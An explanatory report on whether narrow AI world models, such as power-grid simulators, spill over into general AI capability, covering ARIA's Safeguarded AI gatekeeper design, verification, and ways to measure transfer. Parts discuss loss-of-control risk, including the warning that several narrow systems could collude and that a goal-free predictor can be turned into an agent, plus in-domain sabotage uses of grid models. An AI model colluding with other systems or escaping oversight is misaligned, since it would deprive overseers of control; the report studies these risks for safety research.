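# Do narrow world models spill over into general AI capability?

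## What a narrow world model is and how its abilities could spread

A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Engineers have long written such models by hand for systems such as power grids and chemical plants. Machine-learning researchers now also train neural networks as world models, from a network that estimates flows in an electricity grid to systems that generate explorable video worlds. Some safety researchers, including those behind the British Safeguarded AI programme, favour narrow world models, which cover a bounded domain such as a grid, a clinical trial or a laboratory protocol. They do so partly because they hope these models will cause little capability spillover, meaning improvement in AI abilities outside the model's intended domain.

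### A small example

On 28 September 2003, a high-voltage line in Switzerland arced to a tree and disconnected automatically. The current it had carried towards Italy shifted onto parallel lines, causing overloads, and about 56 million people lost power. Grid operators therefore want to know in advance where the power would go if any line failed.

A simple linear approximation gives an answer. Total power is conserved, so whatever the lost line carried spreads over the others, as *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) explains. The share that lands on a particular surviving line is its line outage distribution factor, which *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) defines as the change in flow on that line divided by the flow that the lost line carried beforehand. The prediction is then one line of arithmetic, given in this form by *Fast Security-Constrained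 Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019):

new flow = old flow + factor × earlier flow on the lost line

Suppose three parallel lines carry 100, 60 and 40 megawatts from one region to another, and the 100-megawatt line trips. With factors of 0.6 and 0.4, the second line picks up 60 megawatts and the third picks up 40, so they now carry 120 and 80. If the second line can safely carry only 110 megawatts, protective equipment may disconnect it too, and repeating the calculation puts all 200 megawatts on the third line.

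This calculation is a small world model. The state is the set of flows and the list of lines in service, the action or event is the loss of a line (operators also switch lines out on purpose), and the output is the next state. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists three properties that separate a world model from other predictive models: it responds to specific actions, it can run repeatedly to produce a longer trajectory, and its predictions are used to make decisions. The line calculation has all three. It stops working when an outage cuts the network in two, because the formula then divides by zero.

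### Predictors and agents

The calculation predicts flows but doesn't choose actions. An agent does that using a policy, which is a rule for turning a situation into an action. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) built a predictor and a policy separately for simulated grids. Their predictor is a neural network that takes the state of the grid and a proposed switching action, and estimates how heavily loaded the worst-affected line will be one step later. They trained it on outcomes from a hand-written simulator and then froze it. The policy, a second network, learned to choose from a shortlist of the actions with the lowest predicted overload. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions and a shortlist of 512, the two networks together earned 94.6% of the reward of a controller that simulated candidate actions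 exhaustively, and took roughly a two-hundredth of the time to make each decision.

The exhaustive controller in that comparison has no learned policy. It simulates each candidate action one step ahead and chooses based on the results. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) describes human operators doing something similar when they compute the possible outcomes of an action before taking it. A good predictor therefore becomes an agent once somebody adds a loop and a scoring rule. Predictors and agents do differ, but the difference is a weak safeguard if anyone can add those two parts.

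Predictors and agents combine in much the same way when the environment consists of text. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a training method in which the policy proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each, and a value estimate scores the predicted results. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the task-relevant parts of an environment may evolve. By that definition, a robot model that turns images and instructions directly into movements is primarily a policy, even though it may have learned a lot about physics.

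### Hand-written and learned models

The line-outage formula is hand-written, meaning that a person derived it from the physics, and anyone can check the derivation. In a learned model, training adjusts the weights (the numerical strengths of the connections in a neural network) until the outputs match examples. The examples often come from a hand-written model. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026), for instance, describes training a network to reproduce a conventional grid solver's answers.

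People usually make the switch for speed. *GENCO* (2026), a neural solver for transmission grids, runs up to 30 times faster than Newton–Raphson, a standard iterative method. The switch also matters for spillover because it puts the learned structure in weights that somebody can copy and train further on another problem. People can use a formula to develop other formulas, but it has no weights they can reuse in this way.

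*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, explains three training terms that recur in the debate. Pretraining exposes a model to very large and diverse data and produces a base model with broad background knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data from a particular domain, such as a collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. For an agent in a grid simulator, the reward might depend on how long the power stays on. A developer who wants a narrow world model can train a new network on domain data alone or fine-tune a general base model.

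### The dimensions of narrowness

A world model can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. *Against the Monolithic Wireless World Model* (2026) makes a related point about mobile networks, arguing that a wireless world model is "not yet a model, but only a metaphor" until someone specifies its states and actions. The state could be an electromagnetic field, a queue of data or a map of traffic, and the actions could be anything from beam adjustments to routing rules. At least five dimensions of narrowness bear on spillover.

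The most obvious way a world model can be narrow is in its subject matter. A grid model, for example, covers electricity. A policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), describes a much broader hypothetical model for a wildfire commander, which would combine roads, hospital capacity and the power grid in one continuously updated picture.

Models of the same subject can cover very different ranges of dynamics. The worked example above covers three lines and one linear rule, while *GridSFM* (2026), a network with 15 million parameters, learned from more than 50 grid layouts with 500 to 4,000 connection points each. A model that starts narrow may not stay narrow, because its users have good reasons to want it to do more. Stiasny and Cremer (2026), in *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers*, complain that neural solvers usually suit only highly specific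 tasks, which limits their practical use, and call for a widely reusable one. *GENCO* already handles three kinds of grid calculation in a single architecture.

The action space, the set of things an agent can do, can grow even when the subject stays the same. Dogoulis and Cordy's smallest power grid has 14 substations and 209 actions, and their 36-substation grid has over 300 times as many actions.

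A world model is easier to reuse if it shares an input format with other AI systems. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes some world models that work on symbols, such as objects and the relations between them, and others that predict video frames. A power grid can be described in English sentences, a format every language model uses, or as a table of voltages, which has little in common with the inputs of other AI systems.

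The last dimension is how general the base model is. A grid simulator trained from random weights has learned only from grid data, whereas one fine-tuned from a large language model starts with some knowledge of most subjects.

### Narrow by training and narrow by use

*GridSFM* is narrow because its developers trained it on power grids to map demand to an optimal operating point. This task makes it closer to a decision-maker than a pure predictor is. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) instead uses a general language model for a small domain, the text environment ScienceWorld. A prompt tells the model that it is a world model for ScienceWorld and asks for the next observation after each action.

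The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of the same assessment, classifies such cases by what the model could do. A model is general-purpose if it can perform, or people can adapt it to perform, a wide variety of tasks, and it still counts as general-purpose after someone adapts it to a narrower set. EU practice is similar. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Using a model for a narrow task therefore doesn't by itself make the model narrow. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model's general abilities stay the same. Fine-tuning does change them, so any spillover depends on how the additional training affects the model's abilities elsewhere.

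A model can also be general-purpose within one field. The 2025 report counts systems as general-purpose if they perform a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within a domain such as structural biology. It gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. The 2026 edition says this is because people can adapt models trained on protein structure to predict protein interactions, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides.

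The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply a different test. Under their indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only on weather patterns or physical systems does not meet this criterion, even with ten times as much training computation. The Commission reasons that no other kind of output confers as wide a range of capabilities as language. It allows exceptions in both directions and acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy.

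So a molecular model could pass the Safety Report's test and fail the Commission's. The Safety Report's test is better at identifying reuse within a science, while the Commission's is better for models that can move between unrelated kinds of work. Neither test measures how much a model would improve AI elsewhere.

### Three routes out of a domain, and one harm that stays inside

An ability can spread beyond its domain by three routes. This classification is the report's own and is based on what a recipient needs to obtain.

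Transfer through weights occurs when someone uses a trained model's parameters as the starting point for another task. The protein models that Bengio and colleagues describe are an example, since what they learn for one prediction problem helps with several others. Whether this counts as spillover depends on how broadly the domain is defined, since designing peptides falls outside "protein structure" but within "structural biology". This route requires access to the weights, so it isn't available for a hand-written model, which has no trained weights to reuse.

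Anyone who can run a narrow world model can use it as a training environment, in which a general agent practises and gets better at something else. Zidan and colleagues describe an influential early case in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained policies inside a learned model of a task and then moved them back to the actual task. This shows that practice in a model can carry over within one domain. Spillover would require a further gain, such as an agent learning to plan in a grid simulator and then planning better in a warehouse. Writing the simulator by hand would not prevent spillover, because an agent can practise in it just as well.

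A published paper may be enough for developers to reuse a narrow world model's methods, without its weights or a running simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber's system compressed images into a compact state and predicted how that state would evolve. PlaNet and Dreamer later refined this design for planning and for learning behaviour, and Genie scaled it up into interactive virtual worlds learned from internet video. The early models were small and tied to single tasks, but the design worked at larger scale and for other tasks. Reuse of methods is also the hardest route to assess, because we can rarely know whether developers of broad systems would have arrived at the same design without the narrow ones.

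In-domain misuse is a separate risk because it involves no spillover. An operator can use the line-outage calculation to find the line whose loss would most harm the grid, and a saboteur could use it for the same purpose. US regulators acted on this concern long before learned world models were common. In October 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered grid planning data out of public view for national security reasons, according to FERC's *Form No. 715 Data*. The restricted parts of the Form No. 715 filing include the power flow base cases, which an engineer would use to set up a grid model. FERC describes such material as detail that could help someone plan an attack. Making a model narrower does not reduce this danger, and may increase it if the narrower model is also more accurate.

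Dual-use risk is the risk that work done for a beneficial purpose also enables harm or speeds up dangerous capabilities. Stanford HAI applies the term to world models in general, arguing that they could make capable autonomous systems cheaper and so help entrants with fewer resources gain a military advantage. This argument does not establish that a simulator of one power grid would have the same effects.

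### Stating the question

Whether narrow world models spill over less depends on what they are compared with and on what AI agents can already do. A learned grid model could be compared with a hand-written solver, a broad simulator of the physical world, or a general language model trained for the same money. It may add more to general capability than the solver and far less than the other two. A model also adds little if it teaches agents something they already do well.

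An account of spillover also has to specify the route, because a precaution against one route may leave the others open. Keeping the weights secret blocks direct reuse of the parameters, but an agent could still train in a simulator that outsiders can query, and a competitor could still copy a published architecture.

A funder should compare the spillover from one broad model with the total spillover from all the narrow models needed to deliver the same benefits, such as preventing outages, improving trials or avoiding experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that a broad simulator adds ten units to general AI capability and serves twenty domains equally well, while a narrow model adds one unit and serves one domain. The narrow model spills over less in total but twice as much per domain. In practice, no agreed unit of this kind exists, and transfer is difficult to measure.

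## The Safeguarded AI programme and the argument for narrow domains

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed to show that AI could manage part of the physical world with a mathematical guarantee of safety. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, planned a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating capacity on mobile networks.

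Dalrymple's starting point was that companies' tests of AI can uncover problems but give little assurance about prompts or uses that nobody tried. In an evaluation, a model answers a finite set of questions, and in red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions, which requires a proof.

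### How the gatekeeper works

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes the three parts of a guaranteed safe AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

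Dalrymple called his version a gatekeeper and planned to build each part with frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. One copy of a frontier model would help domain experts write the world model and the specification, and teams of people would then audit both. Another copy would become the controller, the system that runs the grid or the supply chain. A third would search for a proof that the controller is safe and attach a certificate with enough information for a very simple program to check the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, because the program would reject an invalid proof.

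A barrier certificate, one of the kinds Dalrymple listed, shows how this can work. Suppose an AI controls the three parallel power lines from the previous section, and the specification allows at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of an overload. The certificate gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score must never be negative, it must be at least 1 whenever a line is overloaded, and until an overload happens its average must not rise from one step to the next. If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance of an overload is at most 0.001, since a higher chance would push the average score above its starting value. Checking these three conditions is much easier than finding a suitable score, which may be very hard.

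The design also includes a backup controller that takes over when the verifier can't approve the main one. The backup has stronger guarantees but usually performs worse. While the system runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model's assumptions.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Heavily loaded power lines heat up and sag, so a plan verified against a grid model that ignores nearby trees could still cause a blackout. People can audit a model of a grid far more thoroughly than a model of society, which is a good reason to prefer narrow domains. But that reason concerns the reliability of the guarantee and doesn't bear directly on capability spillover.

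### The criteria for a domain

Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early application. A domain should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. The remaining difficulty should come from the number of components or, less preferably, from the amount of computation required. A domain should also be "predictable in principle", so that small differences in the starting conditions don't make the forecast unreliable. Power flow in a grid meets both criteria, but the exact weather on a given day next year isn't predictable in principle.

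The other criteria are mostly practical. The problem should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to one whose solution would be "a game-changer". Operators should have an existing method to compare the new one with, and they should be holding back from AI because it isn't reliable enough. The benefits should reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the team should have a plan for dealing with any bias in the data.

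None of the seven criteria covers whether a model would improve AI elsewhere, though "known in principle" is indirectly relevant. A model of a well-understood domain mostly encodes knowledge that scientists have already published, so AI developers would learn little about the world from its release. They could still learn how to do fast computations on systems with thousands of interacting parts, which is useful in many fields.

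The size criterion has the opposite effect, since it favours domains in which the models are meant to grow. Dalrymple's longer list of possible applications also included some that are not clearly narrow, such as robots in human environments and the planning of research and development, from short-term project management to long-term portfolios. An AI company would have an obvious use for a system that is good at planning research.

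### Where the first thesis located the risk

The first thesis had different secrecy rules for different parts of the programme. Dalrymple wanted the modelling language, the proof checker and the user interfaces to be open source. Openness would speed up adoption, and he hoped countries might eventually use the same tools to check each other's AI systems. Companies could treat the models and controllers they built for particular domains as their own property "in the ordinary way".

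The strict rules applied to the machine-learning work. The team would work in a secure environment, under non-disclosure agreements, and would protect its model weights and most of its concrete algorithmic ideas. Dalrymple's reason was that this work, if successful, "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents.

The difference makes sense given what the machine-learning team was supposed to produce. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* described the programme's goal as a "general-purpose AI workflow for constructing domain-specific AI agents". A grid controller does one job, but a method for making controllers satisfy any specification would work just as well for a malicious one. So Dalrymple expected much more danger from the general method than from the narrow products.

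ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for this work, compared the arrangement to a secure production facility. Frontier AI would stay inside, and "narrower AI applications" with guarantees would come out. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation and barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on technical questions and up to 40 on governance, security, funding and other organisational matters.

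This plan offers some support for the hope that narrow models spill over less, but it rested on the judgement of someone who had thought carefully about the risks, not on an experiment. The rule for narrow products was also looser than it may sound, because ordinary property rights let a company keep its model secret but don't require it to. The power-flow data that US regulators removed from public view in 2001 would have been just as sensitive inside a narrow product. Security against that kind of misuse within a domain would have depended on the companies and existing law.

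### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award shortly before the October 2025 application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the capabilities the specialised team was supposed to develop, and that he would probably have turned down every applicant.

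Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, confirmed in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million had moved to the tooling. She gave two reasons for the wider change of direction. Frontier AI was advancing quickly, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The second reason matters because narrow systems had a strategic role in the original plan. Dalrymple hoped that countries would agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, such a deal could be rational if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. Under the deal, certified narrow systems would replace general agents in important jobs. Without it, companies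 are likely to build both, and any spillover from the narrow systems adds to the progress that general AI makes anyway.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives another reason for dropping a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure. The programme's applications were meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. ARIA made that plan assuming that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available, but it now considers the assumption false. It let the existing projects finish and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA may still run later demonstrations in areas such as energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

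The pivot changes the baseline for measuring spillover, but it is not evidence that narrow models spill over more than Dalrymple had thought. If general models were about to acquire the team's skills anyway, publishing its methods would have added less to general capability than the secrecy rules implied. The case for funding specialised work weakened for the same reason.

### One modelling language for every domain

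After the pivot, the programme's largest technical bet is on deliberately general tools. Ammann wants a "meta-ontology", a common foundation for building modelling languages for particular fields. An ontology for power grids would list things such as lines and generators. A meta-ontology provides the rules for describing any kind of thing and how it changes, whether the change follows differential equations, is random or happens in discrete steps. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory of data tables behind the database language SQL.

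This idea was already in the first thesis. Dalrymple's initial list of formalisms to unify included differential equations and Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run in parallel. It also included large language models, as a type of probabilistic program.

Starting with a narrow application does almost nothing to prevent its methods from being reused in other domains. If someone found a better way to represent uncertainty in a grid model, people modelling epidemics or factories could use it immediately, as the common language is meant to allow. Methods would spread more slowly if grid models were developed separately, in their own formats.

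A common language also lets people join narrow models together. Dalrymple's examples were a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid and a vaccine project that changes the course of an epidemic. Enough connected models would form a broad simulator, even if every team worked on a narrow domain. Unlike a broad neural simulator, it would have parts that people could inspect and no weights to reuse, but a general agent could still train in it.

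ARIA expects AI developers to use the tools for training. In the November interview, Dalrymple said frontier companies are eager for new and difficult tasks, such as writing a firewall together with a proof that it is secure. ARIA plans to open-source the toolkit so that these companies can "advance formal reasoning capabilities". The proof checker is a good source of rewards because it is hard to cheat. A model can pass software tests by handling only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

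By this report's definitions, that is capability spillover through a training environment, and ARIA regards it as a benefit. Dalrymple argues that models trained with the tools will make the tools more valuable, including for protecting critical infrastructure. The added capability may be modest, since developers were already training models on formal proofs. Ammann's reading list includes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, and an Olympiad-level system described in *Nature* that November. Still, the belief that narrow work should leave general AI unchanged is the wrong reason to fund Safeguarded AI. The better argument is that verified software helps defenders more than improved formal reasoning speeds up everything else.

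### Narrow systems with a general teacher

The wider argument for narrowness starts from the risk of losing control of AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI needs three things to pose this risk: intelligence, goals of its own and the means to act on the world. Limiting its knowledge to one domain restricts its intelligence. They think people might operate narrow agents safely if limited capabilities keep the risk small enough, but warn that several narrow systems could collude.

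Bengio and colleagues' main proposal is a "Scientist AI", a general system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. It has a world model, which generates theories about the data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Because most scientific research concerns a particular field, they suggest that specialised networks may often be enough for now. Where a problem needs broader creativity, they suggest using the general system to train a specialist, either by distillation, in which the specialist learns to reproduce its outputs, or on artificial examples it generates. The specialist would "inherit generalization properties" from the general system while containing knowledge of only the relevant sciences.

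If this worked, a chemistry laboratory could have some of the generalist's skill without its knowledge of politics or computer security. Bengio and colleagues present the idea as a possibility and report no experiment that tests it. If the student inherits a general way of reasoning, it may also be a good starting point for training in another field, whereas a student that learned only chemical facts should be of little use elsewhere. How much transfers would depend on what the student learned, which the subject of its training data would not fully determine.

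The same paper gives the example of Go, whose rules fit on about one page of code and are a complete world model of the game. Playing well takes a large neural network, which can become superhuman by training on games generated from those rules. An assessment of spillover should therefore cover both the world model and any network trained on its output, since the network may contain a great deal that others could reuse even when the model contains very little.

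Although Bengio and colleagues call less general AI an "obvious approach" to the risks, they mainly argue for a system that keeps its generality but lacks goals. They acknowledge that someone could turn this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

AI safety researchers also commonly score systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain, and consider those that score highly on all three the hardest to control. AlphaFold is highly intelligent about proteins, but it is neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but there would be little risk of losing control of it in the sense that concerns these researchers, because it could only drive.

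The scheme gives a convincing reason to worry less about a narrow system acting independently. But that reason applies to the system as deployed, and spillover depends on what other people can make from it. For example, the architecture of a self-driving car's predictor could help with household robots even if the car only ever drives.

### What broadly competent agents must contain

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a predictive model of that environment, whether or not anyone trained it to predict. Developers therefore have little room to avoid the issue by building capable agents without world models.

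The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that don't change. The agent receives goals that may involve many steps. For every goal up to a given length, its chance of success must be within a fixed margin of the best possible. An observer can then estimate, from the agent's choices alone, how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The estimate gets more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

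The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose a switch on a grid fails 30% of the time. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, operating the switch 100 times with at most 20 failures or with more than 20. A competent agent chooses the second. If the observer raises the threshold to 40, the agent chooses the first. Its preference changes at around 30, so the observer can infer the failure rate without asking the agent for a prediction.

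In this result, "general" means able to achieve many goals within one environment. An agent that can achieve any goal on a small grid must contain a model of that grid, but it need not know anything about warehouses. Richens and colleagues also showed that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. A narrow controller that always makes the best next move could be such an agent.

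The theorem also shows only that competence implies a world model, so it doesn't prove that giving a general agent a grid model would make the agent better at anything else. It does suggest that developers of general agents will end up with world models of whatever environments their agents master. A separately built narrow model would then add little in those environments, and more in domains the agents had not yet learned.

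### The legal line and the need for a general base

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines usually distinguish general-purpose from specialised models by training compute and type of output, but their examples show that the range of tasks can override this test. A model trained only to transcribe speech produces language, but it counts as specialised even if it exceeds the compute threshold, because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. Models trained only to play chess or video games also fall outside the general-purpose definition.

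These rules are convenient for regulation because a company can apply them before anyone has studied what other systems might learn from its model. But they classify the model without considering the training environment. A network that plays one video game is specialised under the guidelines, yet a developer could use the same game to train a general agent.

A more practical objection to the whole case for narrowness is that useful narrow systems may need general base models. Dalrymple planned to make his controllers from copies of a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues would first fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail, a system that blocks other AIs' dangerous actions, and would train one from scratch only later. ARIA then cancelled its specialised machine-learning work because general models were improving so quickly. If narrow tools depend on general models, demand for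 the tools will help pay for the development of general AI.

The objection is weaker when the general model only helps to build the product. For example, a frontier model could write the equations for a supply chain, and a company could then use the equations without the model. Anyone who stole the equations would learn about that supply chain but not gain a general AI system. But if the product is a fine-tuned language model, a thief who copies the weights also gets most of the base model's abilities.

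It is also hard to make a general model narrow after training. Developers can use "unlearning" methods to suppress its knowledge of chosen subjects, but even methods designed to resist tampering have typically withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Leaving the unwanted material out of the training data has worked better, and a network trained from scratch only on power flows has no suppressed abilities to recover.

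How often developers need to start from a general-purpose model depends on the domain. Researchers have trained useful neural networks for power grids on grid data alone. Some narrow clinical tools, however, are built on language models, partly because so much medical information is in text.

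## How transfer out of a domain is measured

A team that has built a power-grid model could test how much it would add to AI elsewhere by giving the weights to people working on another problem and seeing how much less data they need. The team could also use the model as a simulator to train a general agent, then see whether the agent gets better at unrelated work. Researchers have already developed most of the measures for such tests, usually because they wanted to increase transfer.

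### Data saved by the weights

The best-known measure of transfer through weights is effective data transferred, which Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. It is the amount of extra data from the target domain that a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pretraining.

In a hypothetical example, a team fine-tunes a grid model on 10,000 examples from a water network, and the model predicts water pressure with a certain error. An identical model trained from random weights needs 50,000 examples to reach the same error. The grid training has therefore transferred the equivalent of 40,000 water examples, which has the same effect as having five times as much water data.

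Hernandez and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured transfer from English text to Python code. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, either on Python alone or on text and then Python. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters had learned from text and then from 300,000 characters of Python. The text was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model had seen. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

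D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. For text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by about 2.4. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the transferred data shrinks relative to the Python data as the latter grows. Pretraining on text harmed the smallest models when they were fine-tuned on the largest amounts of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", because the pretrained weights no longer adapt well to the new data.

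If narrow models followed the same pattern, a grid model would help most in domains with little data of their own. But the formula comes from one pair of domains, and Hernandez and colleagues said it was unclear whether it would fit other pairs.

Later researchers have adapted the idea to narrower fields. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate an exchange rate between types of scan in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to fill in missing parts of one type, tested them on the others, and fitted a coefficient for each direction of transfer. From abdominal CT to abdominal MRI the coefficient was 0.56, so 1,000 CT samples were worth 560 MRI samples. In the opposite direction it was 0.42. Because transfer can differ by direction, testing whether language models help with power grids can't show whether grid models help with language. The coefficient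 can't be negative, so this method would miss any harm from pretraining.

Another useful thing to know is whether spillover grows as developers improve a narrow model. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, trained over 120 models of heart traces, with between 20,000 and 200 million parameters. They compared each model's excess loss, meaning its error above the lowest achievable level, on familiar data and on other clinical datasets:

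excess loss elsewhere ≈ K × (excess loss at home)^κ

If κ is 1, halving a model's excess loss in its training domain also halves it in other domains. If κ is 0.5, the same improvement reduces excess loss in other domains by only 29%. On unfamiliar clinical tasks, models trained on the traces themselves transferred up to 7.6 times more efficiently than models trained on diagnostic labels. Models of the same narrow domain can therefore transfer very differently depending on their training.

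Effective data is undefined when a network without pretraining cannot match the pretrained one with any amount of data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) avoids this problem by describing the loss in the target domain directly, as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples.

Loss is an imperfect guide to useful ability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, Shabanzadeh (2026) cites evidence that a stronger penalty on large weights during pretraining can worsen pretraining loss but improve later performance. A test for spillover should therefore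 include tasks that people care about, such as writing working code.

### Counting the cost of pretraining

Effective data leaves out what the pretraining cost. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, include it in a convergence-speed ratio. They count tokens, the small units into which developers divide training data, and compare how many each model needs to reach the same loss:

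speed-up = (baseline's pretraining + main training) ÷ (tested model's pretraining + main training)

In an invented example, a language model needs 10 billion tokens of text to reach a given loss. A second copy first trains on 1 billion tokens of grid data and then needs only 7 billion tokens of text, so the speed-up is 10 ÷ (1 + 7), or 1.25. If the second copy had needed 4 billion tokens of grid data, the ratio would be 10 ÷ (4 + 7), or about 0.91, and the grid data would have slowed training overall despite saving 3 billion tokens of text.

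The right measure depends on who would reuse the model. A company that downloads a finished grid model spends no compute on its pretraining, so it needs to count only the text it saves. A company that would have to generate the grid data and train on it should count both. Publishing the weights can therefore make grid pretraining useful to companies that would not benefit from doing it themselves. In Lee, Han and colleagues' own experiments, which used artificial patterns from cellular automata, the ratio reached 1.6 with all the pretraining counted.

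### Ruling out other explanations

A gain after training on a narrow domain may have little to do with that domain. Four controls help to identify the cause.

The basic control is to train an identical network from scratch on the target task, with settings chosen to suit that training. Hernandez and colleagues used settings that others had tuned for training on text from scratch, and acknowledged that fine-tuning might have worked better with different ones. Lee, Han and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer.

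To control for the compute used in extra training, testers can train another copy of the network for just as long on different data. Lee, Han and colleagues compared their patterns with web text and with an artificial language of nested brackets, keeping the number of tokens, training steps and arithmetic operations the same at each stage. A grid model's developers could do the same with data from a traffic simulator. If both copies improved equally, the gain wouldn't depend on anything special about grids.

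Training a model on corrupted labels tests whether the content of the examples matters. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on simulated diagnosis problems from 256 invented medical specialties. They kept the patients and prompts the same but replaced a growing share of the correct diagnoses with plausible wrong ones. Accuracy on new specialties fell from 35% with correct labels to 19% when every label was wrong, about the same as without fine-tuning.

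For a grid simulator, testers could train an agent with the outcomes of actions scrambled and the format unchanged. If the agent still improved in other domains, it might have learned to read tables or follow long instructions. That would count as spillover, but almost any simulator with the same format could have produced it. Testers also need the agent's score before training, because scrambled outcomes can make the agent worse, which makes the correct outcomes look more helpful than they are.

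The fourth control resets chosen layers to random values after pretraining and measures how much of the gain disappears. In a transformer, attention layers combine information from different parts of the input, while other layers process each part separately. Lee, Han and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers reduced the gain the most. They also gave a new network weights that shared some simple statistics with the trained weights. It did worse than the pretrained network, so the benefit was more than a convenient starting scale for the weights.

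Differences in data format make it less convenient to reuse a model in another domain but don't rule it out, though some layers may have to be reset. A grid model takes voltages as input and a language model takes words, so a developer who wants to reuse the inner layers has to replace the ones that handle inputs and outputs. Lee, Han and colleagues did this too, because their patterns and ordinary text have different vocabularies.

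### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A model may predict its own domain very well and still contain little that helps in other domains. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the inductive-bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some generalisations over others when it has little data.

To use the probe, researchers first decide which underlying state ought to matter, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. They fine-tune copies of the network on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depend only on that state. Then they compare the copies' answers on new inputs.

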